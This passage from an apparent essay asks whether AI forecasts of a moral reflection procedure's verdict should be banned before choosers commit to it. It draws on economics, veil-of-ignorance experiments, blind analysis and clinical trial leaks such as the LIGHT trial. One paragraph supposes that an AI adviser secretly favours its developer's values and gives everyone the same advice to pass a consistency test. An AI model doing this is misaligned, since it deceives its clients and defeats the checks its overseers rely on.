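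A strict production ban would stop an AI from forecasting for a safety reviewer whether a procedure would end in disaster, which is one of the most useful forecasts anyone could make. The Juries Act suggests an exception, because it lets jurors do anything the judge authorises. An authorised reviewer could run the forecast and tell the choosers only whether the verdict was catastrophic for everyone, much as Yudkowsky's Last Judge would. This one-bit screen limits only disclosure, since the AI still has to work out the verdict to classify it. The test has to be catastrophe for everyone, because if the reviewer could also reject outcomes that were catastrophic for a single bloc, the choosers would learn from each rejection that somebody might have been about to win.

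A historian who extrapolates trends in moral opinion might note that concern for animals has grown for two centuries and conclude that a long reflection would probably condemn factory farming. A ban on all forecasts would make this ordinary scholarship illegal. A ban on AI forecasts would allow it unless she had an AI do the extrapolation, even if the data were public and the conclusion were the same. It would be more sensible to ban only forecasts that model a particular procedure the choosers are considering. Hers does not, so she should be free to publish it with or without the AI's help. This exemption would become a loophole if such trends ever proved good enough to predict what a specific assembly would decide.

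The choosers might run a pilot assembly of 1,000 people before setting up the real one. The result could serve as a forecast even if no AI predicted anything. If 60 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen people support a view in an ordinary poll, the margin of error is about three percentage points. An assembly's margin would be larger because its members influence one another. If the procedure depends heavily on who speaks first, the pilot is closer to a single observation than to a thousand. The result would still frighten the losing side. To reduce this problem, the choosers could give the pilot an unrelated moral question, which would test the procedure and reveal less about the disputed verdict. They could also borrow the European rules for companies that sound out investors before announcing a deal. The investors must agree to receive the information, keep it confidential and not trade on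 it, and the company must keep records for at least five years. These terms would be harder to apply to a thousand members of the public than to a few professional investors.

The last case is an AI adviser that recommends a procedure without stating the forecast its advice depends on. A disclosure ban that covered only stated predictions would miss this. The Hybricon case shows why market law also covers recommendations. An officer of the company who had received the email advised one shareholder to sell, and that shareholder passed the advice to another. Both shareholders sold within minutes, and Swedish courts convicted them of insider dealing before the case reached the supreme court. The European regulation covers anyone who acts on such a recommendation if they know, or ought to know, that it is based on inside information.

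An AI adviser may leave no written record of a forecast, and the client may not know that its advice relies on one. One possible test is to ask the adviser about the same choice for clients with opposed values. If it recommends *R* to one bloc and *S* to the other, it is probably relying on the verdicts it expects. But the advice might also differ for innocent reasons, such as how long each bloc is willing to wait. And an adviser that secretly favours its developer's values could pass the test by giving everyone the same advice.

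### When the procedure is itself a forecast

CEV is the hardest case for any of these definitions because it is itself a prediction. Yudkowsky wants the AI to approximate an ideal in which a person is given new knowledge, thinks for a year, and is asked their opinion after fifty years of growing up. Nobody can do this to all of humanity, so the AI estimates the result. He wants the problem set up so that the estimate is "a question of simple fact". In his example, the AI might be 99 percent confident that, in a perfect extrapolation, between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree on some proposition.

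A permanent production ban would therefore forbid CEV. A ban that ended at commitment would allow the final run but hinder the preparation. Yudkowsky expected programmers to spend years tinkering with the starting design, and each trial on a model of real people would give an early estimate of the verdict. The programmers could practise on invented populations instead, but then the choosers would have to commit to a machine that nobody had tried on the people it was meant for. That conflicts with Yudkowsky's rule of trusting nothing until one sees it work. An exemption for trial runs would not help, because anyone who wanted a forecast could call it a trial.

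He also allows that extrapolated people might not want a machine to predict them. In that case CEV should shut itself down harmlessly, though establishing this would require predicting them.

The only ban compatible with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is one on reading the output before the choosers have committed themselves. The AI could compute the result and seal it so that neither the choosers nor the programmers could read it. Once the choosers had committed themselves, somebody could open it or let the AI act on it.

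This ban forbids disclosing forecasts, which could leak in several ways under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). When people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic to predict, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, shut down, or suspend itself. A call about a particular question would suggest that humanity does not agree on it. An AI that acts on early estimates also reveals them through its actions. To prevent this, the choosers would have to commit themselves before the AI did anything.

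A long reflection by living people avoids this difficulty because they can debate without any machine predicting their conclusions. A production ban would therefore not stop the procedure, and AI systems could still check facts and explain arguments. The difficulty gradually returns as machines do more of the thinking. If delegates sent AI copies of themselves to debate for a simulated century, the debate would be both the procedure and a prediction of what the delegates themselves would have concluded.

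A production ban therefore favors some procedures over others. It rules out CEV or makes it very risky to build, barely affects the long reflection, and leaves it unclear whether anything in between is allowed. Choosers who preferred CEV would have good reason to see the ban as a way of defeating them before the talks began.

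## When not knowing the verdict helps the choosers

People usually decide better when they know more, so anyone who wants to ban forecasts has to explain why the choosers would do better without one, judged by their own values. The argument has four premises:

1. Before any forecast, each bloc expects to do better under a shared procedure than with no agreement.
2. A credible public forecast would show at least one bloc that it would do worse under the procedure than with no agreement, and that bloc would refuse to sign.
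3. The blocs could not then find another agreement about as good.
4. Whatever else the choosers might learn from the forecast is worth less to them than the agreement they would lose.

Economists have studied most parts of this argument.

### A single decision maker should look

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person who can get evidence for free should never expect to do worse by getting it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to earlier work, including an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

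One of Hosiasson's examples illustrates the theorem. A photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that need fine weather. Suppose the trip is worth 10 to him if it is fine and −6 if it rains, staying at home is worth 0, and there is a 50% chance of rain. (The numbers are not hers.) Without a forecast he should go, and the expected value is 2. With a perfect forecast he goes only if it will be fine, and the expected value rises to 5.

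Good's proof compares choosing after an observation with choosing before it. Let *P(Hᵢ)* be the probability of a hypothesis such as rain, *uᵢⱼ* the value of act *j* if that hypothesis is true, and *Eₖ* one possible result of the observation. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result, and expects

*Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ*.

Someone who doesn't look must pick one act for every result, and expects

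*maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ*.

Looking first cannot lower the expected value of a person's choice, because they can still do whatever they would have done without looking. It raises the expected value unless one act is best whatever the observation shows.

The proof assumes that the person maximises expected value, revises probabilities in the standard way and loses nothing by making the observation. It also assumes that the observation does not change how good each act is. A weather forecast meets this condition, since the rain does not depend on whether the photographer has read the forecast. But when the forecast is of a moral verdict and is public, the other bloc reads it too, and its response can change what an act achieves. Bloc A has good prospects in proposing a procedure while bloc B is willing to accept it. Once B has learned that it would lose, it will refuse, and A gains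 nothing from the same proposal.

Given Good's theorem, a ban can help the choosers only if they want different things. If they all ranked the verdicts alike, they would be in the photographer's position and should want every forecast they could get. A single bloc would also gain from a forecast that nobody else knew about, so it might be tempted to make one in secret.

### Why a group may pay for silence

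*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer 1971) shows that a whole community can have good reason to pay someone not to reveal the truth. In its example, people own claims that deliver corn only under certain future conditions. They can trade these claims but cannot grow more corn. If one person secretly learns what will happen, he can make a large profit by selling the claims that are about to become worthless. If everybody learns it at once, prices change but there is no more corn than before. And if people own different claims and the news comes before they have traded, some become rich and others poor, and they can no longer insure one another against that outcome.

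Suppose that one farmer will harvest 144 sacks in a wet year and 36 in a dry one, that her neighbour will harvest the reverse, and that both kinds of year are equally likely. If they agree now to share the total, each is sure of 90 sacks. If somebody announces the kind of year before they agree, the farmer with the larger harvest has no reason to share. With such an announcement coming, each farmer faces an even chance of 144 or 36 sacks. If a farmer's satisfaction is the square root of her harvest, this gamble gives an average satisfaction of 9, the same as 81 sacks for certain. Each farmer would therefore give up as many as 9 sacks to delay the announcement until they had agreed to share.

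Hirshleifer found that an announcement no longer does this harm once people have traded. That supports ending a ban on forecasts once the choosers have committed themselves. He also found that the case for silence weakens when people can use the information to produce more, as farmers could if they heard about a drought in time to plant a different crop. A forecast that a procedure will end in catastrophe is useful in this way because everyone can then avoid the procedure, but a forecast that shows only which bloc will win mostly changes who gets what.

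*The Two Faces of Information*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, combines both effects in one model. Public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but leaves them less able to trade risks with one another. Where trading protects them better, even free and accurate information does harm. But in the model, people also insure one another too little without public information, because each ignores the benefits to everyone else. Keeping a forecast secret may likewise not be enough to make the blocs sign.

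Hirshleifer also gives a reason to expect people to oppose a ban that would help them. He imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner convinced his horse will win might expect to gain $90 from betting. That is too little to pay for the race alone, but several equally confident owners could pay for it together. Similarly, blocs that each expect a forecast to vindicate them might all vote to publish it, even though it would end their agreement. A ban appeals most to people who admit they don't know which bloc the forecast would favor.

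Some writers on AI have used the insurance argument directly. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, observe that nobody is sure who will build advanced AI, or when or where. An extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor, so before the winners are known, most parties should favour an arrangement that shares the gains. Bostrom and his co-authors make a similar point about power: most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and otherwise control none. They also want governments to keep institutions stable enough for people to make such deals.

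Forethought gives a numerical example of a deal between the United States and China. Each has an even chance of overwhelming the other and ending up with 10,000 units of resources, and the loser gets 1 unit. Suppose both care about orders of magnitude, so that going from 1 unit to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth the same as 100 units for certain, so both would prefer an even split, which gives each country 5,000. Both would still accept an even split if one of them had a 90 percent chance of winning, so on these assumptions only a very lopsided forecast would destroy the deal.

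However, the farmers and the two countries reduce their risk by agreeing, whereas a bloc that agrees to follow a reflection procedure's verdict takes on a risk, because the verdict may go against it. A bloc that refuses may be fairly sure of what it will get. Cautious blocs might therefore prefer to divide the future between them, whatever any procedure concludes. The insurance argument shows that forecasts can destroy agreements, but not that cautious people would want this one.

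### Agreeing on rules before knowing one's role

A closer comparison comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who asked in 1962 which voting rules a self-interested person would accept for a new constitution. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, this person weighs two drawbacks. If only a few people must agree to a decision, they can easily impose one that harms everyone else. If nearly everyone must agree, bargaining takes a lot of time and effort. The person picks the rule that minimizes the two drawbacks combined. Since nobody can predict whether they will be on the winning or losing side of later decisions, each person looks for rules that suit an average participant, as players do when they settle the rules before a game.

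Buchanan and Tullock then list the conditions for someone to support a rule that favours their own group. The person must predict which issues will come up and how the generally efficient rule would decide them. They must dislike some of those results and know of a rival rule with better ones. The rival's advantages on those issues must outweigh its disadvantages on all others, and knowing this would take almost complete foresight. Finally, everyone else must agree to the rival rule. AI forecasts could supply the foresight but could not make the other bloc agree, so the two sides would probably deadlock over which procedure to use.

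Buchanan and Tullock rely on two conditions that the choosers may not meet. First, people accept the risk of losing because there will be many decisions and they expect to win some of them, but a reflection procedure might settle a question permanently. Second, they write that their analysis has little relevance to societies split into racial, religious or other groups that form predictable coalitions, if one coalition has a clear advantage when the rules are written. Religious blocs choosing a reflection procedure might know from the start that one of them outnumbers the rest, and a ban on AI forecasts would not take that knowledge away.

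### Two blocs and two procedures

The argument for a ban is easiest to test with numbers. Suppose blocs A and B must choose procedure P or procedure Q. If they fail to agree, each gets an outcome it values at 40. If they agree, the bloc favoured by the verdict gets 90 and the other gets 20.

While nobody can tell which procedure favours which bloc, each bloc has an even chance of getting 90 or 20 under either one. Its expected payoff is 55, so it signs. Then a forecast shows that P favours A and Q favours B. B refuses P because it would get only 20, compared with 40 without an agreement, and A refuses Q for the same reason. Both end up with 40. The forecast has left each bloc 15 below its earlier expected payoff, even though the forecast was accurate and free and both blocs responded rationally.

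This result depends heavily on what happens if the blocs fail to agree. If failure meant a war worth only 10 to each, B would rather lose under P than fight, so even with the forecast the blocs would have a reason to settle, though they would quarrel over P and Q. If failure were worth 60, they would not sign even without the forecast. In this example, ignorance of the verdict makes an agreement possible only if failure is worth between 20 and 55. Someone who thinks any failure to agree would probably end in a catastrophic race to build AI therefore has less reason to fear the forecast, provided the blocs see the danger too.

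A vaguer forecast also does less damage. A bloc will sign if its chance *p* of being favoured satisfies

*90p + 20(1 − p) ≥ 40*,

which requires *p* to be at least 2/7, or about 29 percent. Suppose a forecast gives A a 60 percent chance of being favoured under P and a 40 percent chance under Q. A then expects 62 from P and 48 from Q, and B expects the reverse. Both would still rather accept either procedure than fail. But they now have something to fight over, and they may fail anyway if each waits for the other to give in.

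The blocs' attitude to risk also matters. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people who did not know their place in society would choose principles by looking at the worst position anyone could end up in. A bloc that followed this rule would compare the 20 it might get by signing with the 40 it would get by refusing, and refuse even if it knew nothing about the verdict. The economist John Harsanyi expected people in the same position to choose whatever gave the best overall return. The argument for a ban works only if the blocs reason more as Harsanyi expected.

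So far the only danger has been losing to the other bloc. Now suppose there is a chance *c* that the verdict will be a catastrophe, worth 0 to both blocs, whichever procedure they choose. Signing in ignorance is then worth *(1 − c) × 55*, which is more than 40 only if *c* is below 3/11, or about 27 percent.

A one-bit screen would do better. If it reports a catastrophe for everyone, the choosers refuse to sign and get 40 each. If it doesn't, they still don't know who will win, so they sign and expect 55. Before the screen reports, each bloc expects

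*(1 − c) × 55 + c × 40 = 55 − 15c*.

| Chance of catastrophe | Full public forecast | No forecast | One-bit screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| 10% | 40 | 49.5 | 53.5 |
| 27% | 40 | 40 | 50.9 |
| 50% | 40 | 40 (the blocs refuse to sign) | 47.5 |

With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a complete ban is worth 9.5 more to each bloc than a full forecast, and the screen adds another 4. The screen matters more at higher risks, because without it the blocs would be too frightened to sign. If only one of the two procedures is dangerous, the screen can also direct the blocs to the other.

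These figures overstate the benefit of a complete ban because they are based on the assumption that the blocs know how likely a catastrophe is. If the blocs believed the chance was 10 percent when it was 50, they would sign and get 27.5 on average, which is worse than failing to agree. People choosing a new kind of procedure would have little experience to base an estimate on. This is a strong objection to a complete ban, since a full forecast at least prevents the catastrophe.

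A real screen would make mistakes too. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and the screen misses half of all catastrophes. If it also stops 10 percent of acceptable verdicts by mistake, each bloc expects about 50.2, slightly more than with no forecast. If it stops 15 percent, the blocs would do slightly better without the screen. A screen that flags every strange future as a catastrophe could easily do worse than that.

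### Payments and lotteries

A payment between the blocs might still let them agree after a forecast. Under P, A gets 90 and B gets 20, so A could pay B 35 and leave both with 55. Any payment between 20 and 50 would leave both better off than failing to agree. If such payments were easy to arrange, a public forecast would do little harm and there would be no need to ban it.

But compensation has to be something the loser values. If the two blocs want land or computing power, A can hand some over. If B thinks the verdict permits a grave wrong everywhere, it may not regard extra land as compensation. A could let B's values govern a third of the future, but then the blocs would no longer be following the verdict in that third, and would be making the kind of compromise they had hoped a reflection procedure would let them avoid.

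Bargaining also becomes harder as the number of blocs grows. Buchanan and Tullock point out that when everyone must consent, each person can demand the entire benefit of the agreement in return for signing. They suggest that in large groups the time and effort needed to reach agreement might approach infinity. The choosers could avoid some of this by requiring less than unanimity, but then the others might outvote a bloc that was forecast to lose.

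After the forecast, the blocs could toss a coin to decide between P and Q, which would require no compensation. Each would again expect 55. If the forecast also showed that a procedure would end in catastrophe, they could reject it before the toss. With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, each would expect 53.5, the same as with a one-bit screen. So if the blocs can agree to a fair lottery and keep to the result, a full forecast leaves them no worse off.

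That weakens the claim that a lost agreement cannot be replaced, but the two sides may instead argue over which procedures enter the lottery. Suppose A proposes three variants of P alongside Q and argues that a fair draw should give each procedure the same chance. B would have a one in four chance of winning and an expected value of 37.5, so it would refuse. With two variants of P, it would expect about 43 and might grudgingly accept. Each side therefore has a reason to invent more procedures that favour it and to dispute whether the other side's are really distinct. Without forecasts, neither side would know which procedures favoured it.

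The blocs could toss a coin for the right to choose a procedure, which would make the number of variants irrelevant. But forecasts would help the winner find the most one-sided procedure available. If that procedure were worth 95 to the winner and 0 to the loser, each bloc would expect 47.5 before the toss, and half the gain from agreeing would be lost. With more than two blocs, they would also have to decide how many lottery tickets each bloc got, and a bloc might split in two to get an extra ticket.

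A lottery works best when there are only a few procedures and the blocs have already agreed on the list. They could draw up that list before any forecast and toss a coin afterwards, which would shorten the period in which they needed to stay ignorant. They would still have to trust the loser to keep its word. The loser of a coin toss knows immediately that it has lost and may want to leave while it still can. Choosing in ignorance only postpones this problem, because the losers will find out when the verdict arrives.

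The same difficulty affects any attempt to protect people from hasty agreements. Forethought's short case for early deals, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, recommends requiring people to show they understand what they are signing, limiting how much of their future resources they can stake, and letting them cancel deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made. A right to cancel would tempt a losing bloc to claim it had been confused. A limit on stakes seems safer. If it guaranteed some of the losing bloc's interests and so raised its outcome from 20 to 45, even a perfect forecast would not give that bloc a reason to prefer failure.

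### Experiments behind a veil

Rawls's veil of ignorance is the best-known device for making people choose fairly by limiting what they know. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, an article on deliberate ignorance, explains that the people behind the veil do not know their own or anyone else's social status, race, gender, wealth, abilities or psychological dispositions. They cannot pick principles that favour themselves, so Rawls thought they would pick fair ones.

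Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested part of this idea at the AI company DeepMind. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four players harvesting trees in separate fields, some with many trees and some with few. The participant chose a principle for the group's AI assistant, either to help the players who were worst off at the start or to collect as many trees as possible. The second principle meant helping players who already had good fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while the others found out only afterwards.

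| Study | People recruited | What was different | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the basic version | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played a real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | The principles were called only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

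An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing to help the worst off to about 72 percent. The large figure in the first study is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, and the two biggest studies give a better idea of the effect's size. When Weidinger and colleagues removed the verbal descriptions of the principles, they no longer detected an effect. Ignorance may not help people much if they don't understand what kind of rule they are choosing.

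The result most relevant to an agreement on procedures concerns whether participants kept their choices after learning their position. The researchers gave each of them a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some now had a selfish reason to switch. In the second study, 66 percent of those who had chosen to help the worst off without knowing their position kept that choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known. Among people who had chosen to collect the most trees, the figures were 29 and 33 percent, so ignorance did not make that choice more durable. This suggests that people may keep an agreement made in ignorance if they think it is fair. But the extra round was hypothetical, the largest harvesting bonus in the first study was £1.50, and no participant faced a decision by others to overrule their religion.

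Participants who didn't know their position were also more likely to mention fairness when explaining their choice. In the first study, behind the veil, mentioning fairness explained 51 percent of the variation in choices by the researchers' measure, while attitude to risk explained 6.5 percent. This suggests ignorance may have a benefit that the two-bloc calculation leaves out. A coin toss can restore each bloc's expected 55, but each bloc still knows exactly which procedure it wants and may spend the negotiations thinking about how to win.

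The experiments hid a different fact from the one a ban on forecasts would hide. Participants knew how each principle would affect every field but not which field was theirs. Under a ban, people choosing a reflection procedure would know their own values but not the verdict. Gabriel and McKee (2023) note in *How can we build human values into AI?* that the effects of the principles were relatively clear in their study, and that this will not always be so. In principle, hiding either fact would work. If the members of bloc B could forget which bloc they belonged to, they could read that P favoured A and still consider P impartially. No law could make them forget, so a ban has to hide the verdict.

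The experiments also had no negotiation. One person chose for the whole group, so nobody could refuse a principle and leave everyone worse off. In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and her colleague Iason Gabriel told Nautilus that the work was a proof of concept with fairly few participants in one country, and that real rules for AI would need democratic legitimacy. A better test for a ban would let groups with opposed moral views bargain over a procedure, show some of them an accurate forecast, and count how many failed to agree.

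### Rejecting a procedure because of its verdict

The two-bloc example treats the verdict only as good or bad news for each side. Joe Carlsmith has argued that what a procedure would conclude can also be a reason to doubt the procedure. Suppose someone trusts a way of reflecting, then learns that it would make them give up a value they cherish. They might decide that the value was a mistake, or that the way of reflecting was wrong, partly because it would make them give up that value.

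In one of his examples, an altruist learns that reading a particular novel would turn him into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. He may think beforehand that it would brainwash him, but after reading it he would think it had shown him a better way to live. An accurate forecast does not settle which view is right, but it gives him a chance to consider the question. He would have lost that chance if he had already bound himself to a procedure that included the novel.

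This is a serious objection to a ban. The choosers would be promising to follow a procedure without one of the ordinary ways of checking whether it deserves their trust. A bloc with reason to think the procedure was biased against it would suffer most. A one-bit screen would not help this bloc, because a verdict that destroyed only its values would pass.

Defenders of a ban can reply that Carlsmith's reasoning lets each bloc reject whatever it dislikes. The same reasoning would have given Yudkowsky's Americans of 1800 grounds to veto the future, and two blocs with opposed values would never accept the same procedure. A bloc that refuses P today might have endorsed P's verdict after hearing the arguments. B now values losing at 20, but after reflection it might value the same outcome at 90.

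Later approval of a procedure proves little because, as Carlsmith points out, almost any process that changes people's values, including brainwashing, can leave them approving of it. He also says only that a disliked verdict can be a reason for doubt, so a reasonable person can dislike the verdict and still accept the procedure.

A verdict is a stronger reason to doubt a procedure the more surprising it would be from a sound one. Suppose a bloc is 80 percent confident that a procedure is sound. It thinks a sound procedure would discard one of its cherished values half the time, and a corrupt one 90 percent of the time. Learning that the procedure discards that value should lower the bloc's confidence from 80 to 69 percent, which gives it little reason to withdraw. Now suppose the verdict is that torture for entertainment is acceptable, and that a sound procedure would reach this verdict 1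 percent of the time and a corrupt one 20 percent. The bloc's confidence should fall from 80 to 17 percent.

By this calculation, forecasts are most informative about verdicts that nearly everyone would reject, and a screen could report many of those if its test for catastrophe were broad enough. Forecasts are less informative where the blocs already disagree, and they also do the most to prevent agreement there, so the calculation favours hiding the disputed part of the verdict. But it assumes that whether a procedure is sound or corrupt doesn't depend on what people choose to trust, and Carlsmith doubts this. If he is right, people use the forecast to help decide what kind of person to become, and a reviewer cannot make that decision for them by reporting that the verdict is safe.

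The choosers could recover part of what they lose by testing a procedure on an unrelated question that both blocs consider settled. For example, they might ask whether a procedure that began with the opinions of people in 1800 would have condemned slavery. A procedure that passed this test could still go wrong on unsettled questions, such as how to treat digital minds.

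## Chosen ignorance in medicine, science and security

The two-bloc example gives people a reason to stay ignorant of a verdict, but it doesn't show that they could do so. People in several fields already try to avoid learning certain things. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel call this deliberate ignorance, which they define in *Homo Ignorans* (2016) as the conscious choice not to seek or use knowledge.

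Hertwig and Engel think deliberate ignorance has several uses. People avoid information to spare themselves distress or regret, to preserve a surprise, to keep up their effort, to gain an advantage over others, to stay impartial, or because they already have too much to read. A ban on forecasts would mainly serve impartiality, like the screen that hides a musician from the judges at an orchestra audition. It would also have a strategic use, because a negotiator who doesn't know which procedure favours her side has no reason to hold out for it. But Hertwig and Engel describe people who choose ignorance for themselves, while a ban would also bind people who would rather know.

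### Genetic tests and secret police files

Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disease that usually appears in middle age. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of carrying the gene, and a test can detect it decades before symptoms appear. *The calculus of ignorance*, a review of a later book by Hertwig and Engel, reports that less than a quarter of people at risk choose to find out. It adds that most people who learn the answer, good or bad, are happier than those who remain uncertain. That finding comes from a 1992 study by Wiggins and colleagues, whose participants had approached a Canadian testing programme. People who stay away from such programmes may be right to expect that they would cope less well with bad news than those participants did.

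The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine protects their choice. It entitles people to know what doctors have learned about their health, and requires doctors to respect the wishes of anyone who would rather not know. But relatives can still take the test. If a woman tests positive for the Huntington's gene and her grandfather had the disease, she learns that her parent on that side carries the gene too, even if that parent had decided never to find out. A bloc that didn't want to know a verdict would be in the parent's position whenever another bloc forecast it.

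Some fertility clinics have tested a couple's embryos for a disease gene that one parent may carry, transferred only embryos without it, and not told that parent whether any embryo had it. If there is no embryo to transfer, the parent may guess why, so the clinic might have to fake a transfer to keep the secret. Anyone who acts on a sealed forecast of a moral verdict could face a similar choice between revealing it and lying.

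Ignorance can protect relations between people, as with the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. After reunification, Germans could apply to read what the Stasi had recorded about them, and many never did. Hertwig and the historian Dagmar Ellerbrock (2022) studied people who believed they had a file and had decided not to read it. Many said the contents no longer mattered to them. Some feared learning that a friend, relative or colleague had informed on them. People gave these explanations decades later, and it may be easier to tell a researcher that a file is irrelevant than to admit fear of whose name is in it.

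This resembles Yudkowsky's hope that people who don't know whether they have anything to fight over can agree not to care. It has lasted for decades without a ban because each person can choose not to read their own file. A forecast of a collective verdict would concern everyone, and people could find it hard to avoid if a newspaper printed it.

### Blind analysis in physics

Scientists tend to look hard for mistakes when a result surprises them and to stop looking when it matches their expectations. A remedy common in particle physics is blind analysis, in which researchers hide the true result from themselves until they have decided how to analyse the data. The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended in *Nature* in 2015 that more fields adopt it.

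One way to do this is to have a computer add a secret number *b* to every result. If two methods of analysis give *x₁* and *x₂*, the researchers see *x₁ + b* and *x₂ + b*. The difference is still *x₁ − x₂*, so the researchers can tell that the methods disagree and look for the error without knowing which method gives the answer they were hoping for.

Physicists on the Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, hid their result from themselves by altering a clock. Two people outside the team set the clock to a secret rate, which the physicists needed to calculate their final number. In 2021 they finished the analysis, voted to reveal the result, and only then learned the rate. A ban on forecasts would likewise require the people choosing a moral reflection procedure to settle on one before seeing its result.

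The physicists had good reasons to cooperate, since they wanted a correct number and their colleagues would have trusted it less if they had peeked. Religious blocs choosing a reflection procedure, however, want particular verdicts, and a bloc that peeked at a forecast might gain a great deal.

The choosers could still borrow the technique by shuffling the names of the blocs. A reviewer could then report that procedure P gives one bloc 90 and the other 20 without saying which is which, and the choosers could drop P as too lopsided. This would work for a division of land or computing power, but not if the reviewer had to describe the verdict, because the choosers could guess which bloc would welcome a verdict such as compulsory prayer.

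### Monitoring boards in clinical trials

During a drug trial, which can last for years, someone has to check that the drug isn't killing people. This is the job of a data monitoring committee, the subject of the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). In the law firm Morgan Lewis's summary, the committee's experts regularly review the accumulating results for each treatment. They advise the sponsor, usually the drug's maker, to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor sets up the committee but does not control it, and normally neither the sponsor nor the trial's doctors see the interim results.

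*The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a guideline for reporting trials, warns that leaks of interim results, or even speculation about them, can affect how doctors treat patients, report side effects and judge outcomes. The trial would then partly measure the doctors' expectations.

Monitoring boards sometimes keep results even from the government. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the British medicines regulator repeatedly asked the board of the RECOVERY trial either to suspend recruitment or to hand over death figures for the treatments being compared. According to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*, the board followed the principle that regulators judge a trial most objectively if they have had no part in monitoring it. Under the trial's rules, the secrecy for each comparison ended 28 days after the last patient had joined it.

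In another case a board refused to release a forecast. The funder of a heart trial wanted to know the trial's chances of success before paying for more work, as *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* recounts. It asked for the conditional power, which is the probability that a trial will end with a statistically significant result, given the data so far and assuming that the treatment works as well as the designers expected. The board thought that this number would give away the interim results. A standard formula shows why:

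*CP = Φ((Z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t))*.

Here *t* is the fraction of the evidence collected so far, *Z* is the new treatment's lead in standard errors, *θ* is the lead the designers expect at the end, and *Φ* converts the result into a probability. Outsiders usually know *t* and *θ*, so they can calculate *Z* from the conditional power. In a trial designed to have a 90 percent chance of success, *θ* is about 3.24. Halfway through such a trial, a conditional power of 32 percent would mean that the treatments had done equally well so far, and 94 percent would mean that the new one was two standard errors ahead.

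*Survey of professional views on sharing interim results*, however, cites evidence that boards often share results that could reveal how a treatment is doing, for instance when they recommend stopping a trial early or when a regulator needs data to approve a drug. In two reviews of trials with adaptive designs, which can be changed partway through, 60 and 76 percent of the trials reported no method of preventing bias from interim analyses, though some may have had one without reporting it.

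### The LIGHT trial

The LIGHT trial tested whether the weight-loss drug Contrave, a combination of naltrexone and bupropion, harmed the heart. The FDA had delayed approving Contrave because earlier trials had found small increases in blood pressure and heart rate. In 2015 a company published early results from LIGHT while the trial was still running, and the trial then ended early.

*Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) describes a two-stage trial that the FDA required. The researchers randomly assigned 8,910 overweight or obese people to Contrave or a placebo and counted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. They then calculated the hazard ratio, which is the rate of these events on the drug divided by the rate on the placebo. After about 87 events, they had to rule out a hazard ratio of 2 or more with 95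 percent confidence. If they did, the FDA could approve the drug while the trial continued to 378 events, when they had to rule out a ratio of 1.4 or more.

This plan required the interim results to stay secret between the two stages. Only a small team at the drug's maker, Orexigen, was supposed to see them, and only to apply for approval. The company's business leaders, the trial's doctors and its patients were not supposed to learn the results, and the FDA agreed not to disclose them.

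The monitoring committee gave Orexigen the interim results in November 2013. They were far better than the company needed, with a hazard ratio of 0.59. Orexigen shared them with more than 100 people inside and outside the company, according to *Diet Drug Study Crashes and Burns in the Wake of Leaked Results* (2015), a report on NEJM's blog. In September 2014, before the results were public, the FDA approved Contrave but complained that far too many people knew them. It ruled that the LIGHT trial could no longer establish whether the hazard ratio was below 1.4. Orexigen would have to run a second trial, which the trade publication BioWorld estimated would cost $150 million to $200 million.

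According to the law firm Goodwin, Orexigen had also applied in July 2014 for a patent on a method of reducing cardiovascular risk. The patent included the interim results, which became public when it was issued in March 2015. Orexigen's shares rose 32 percent, according to BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015). Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led the trial, said the release was "strictly forbidden".

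Nissen and his academic colleagues concluded that they could not complete the trial as planned, and the companies agreed in May to end it. The academics then published the halfway results on their own, because they thought patients were taking Contrave in the mistaken belief that it protected the heart. By the halfway point, most of the apparent benefit had disappeared.

| Stage of the trial | Events on placebo | Events on Contrave | Hazard ratio |
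|---|---|---|---|
| About 25% of planned events | 59 | 35 | 0.59 |
| About 50% of planned events | 102 | 90 | 0.88 |
| Last contact with patients, about 64% | 124 | 119 | 0.95 |

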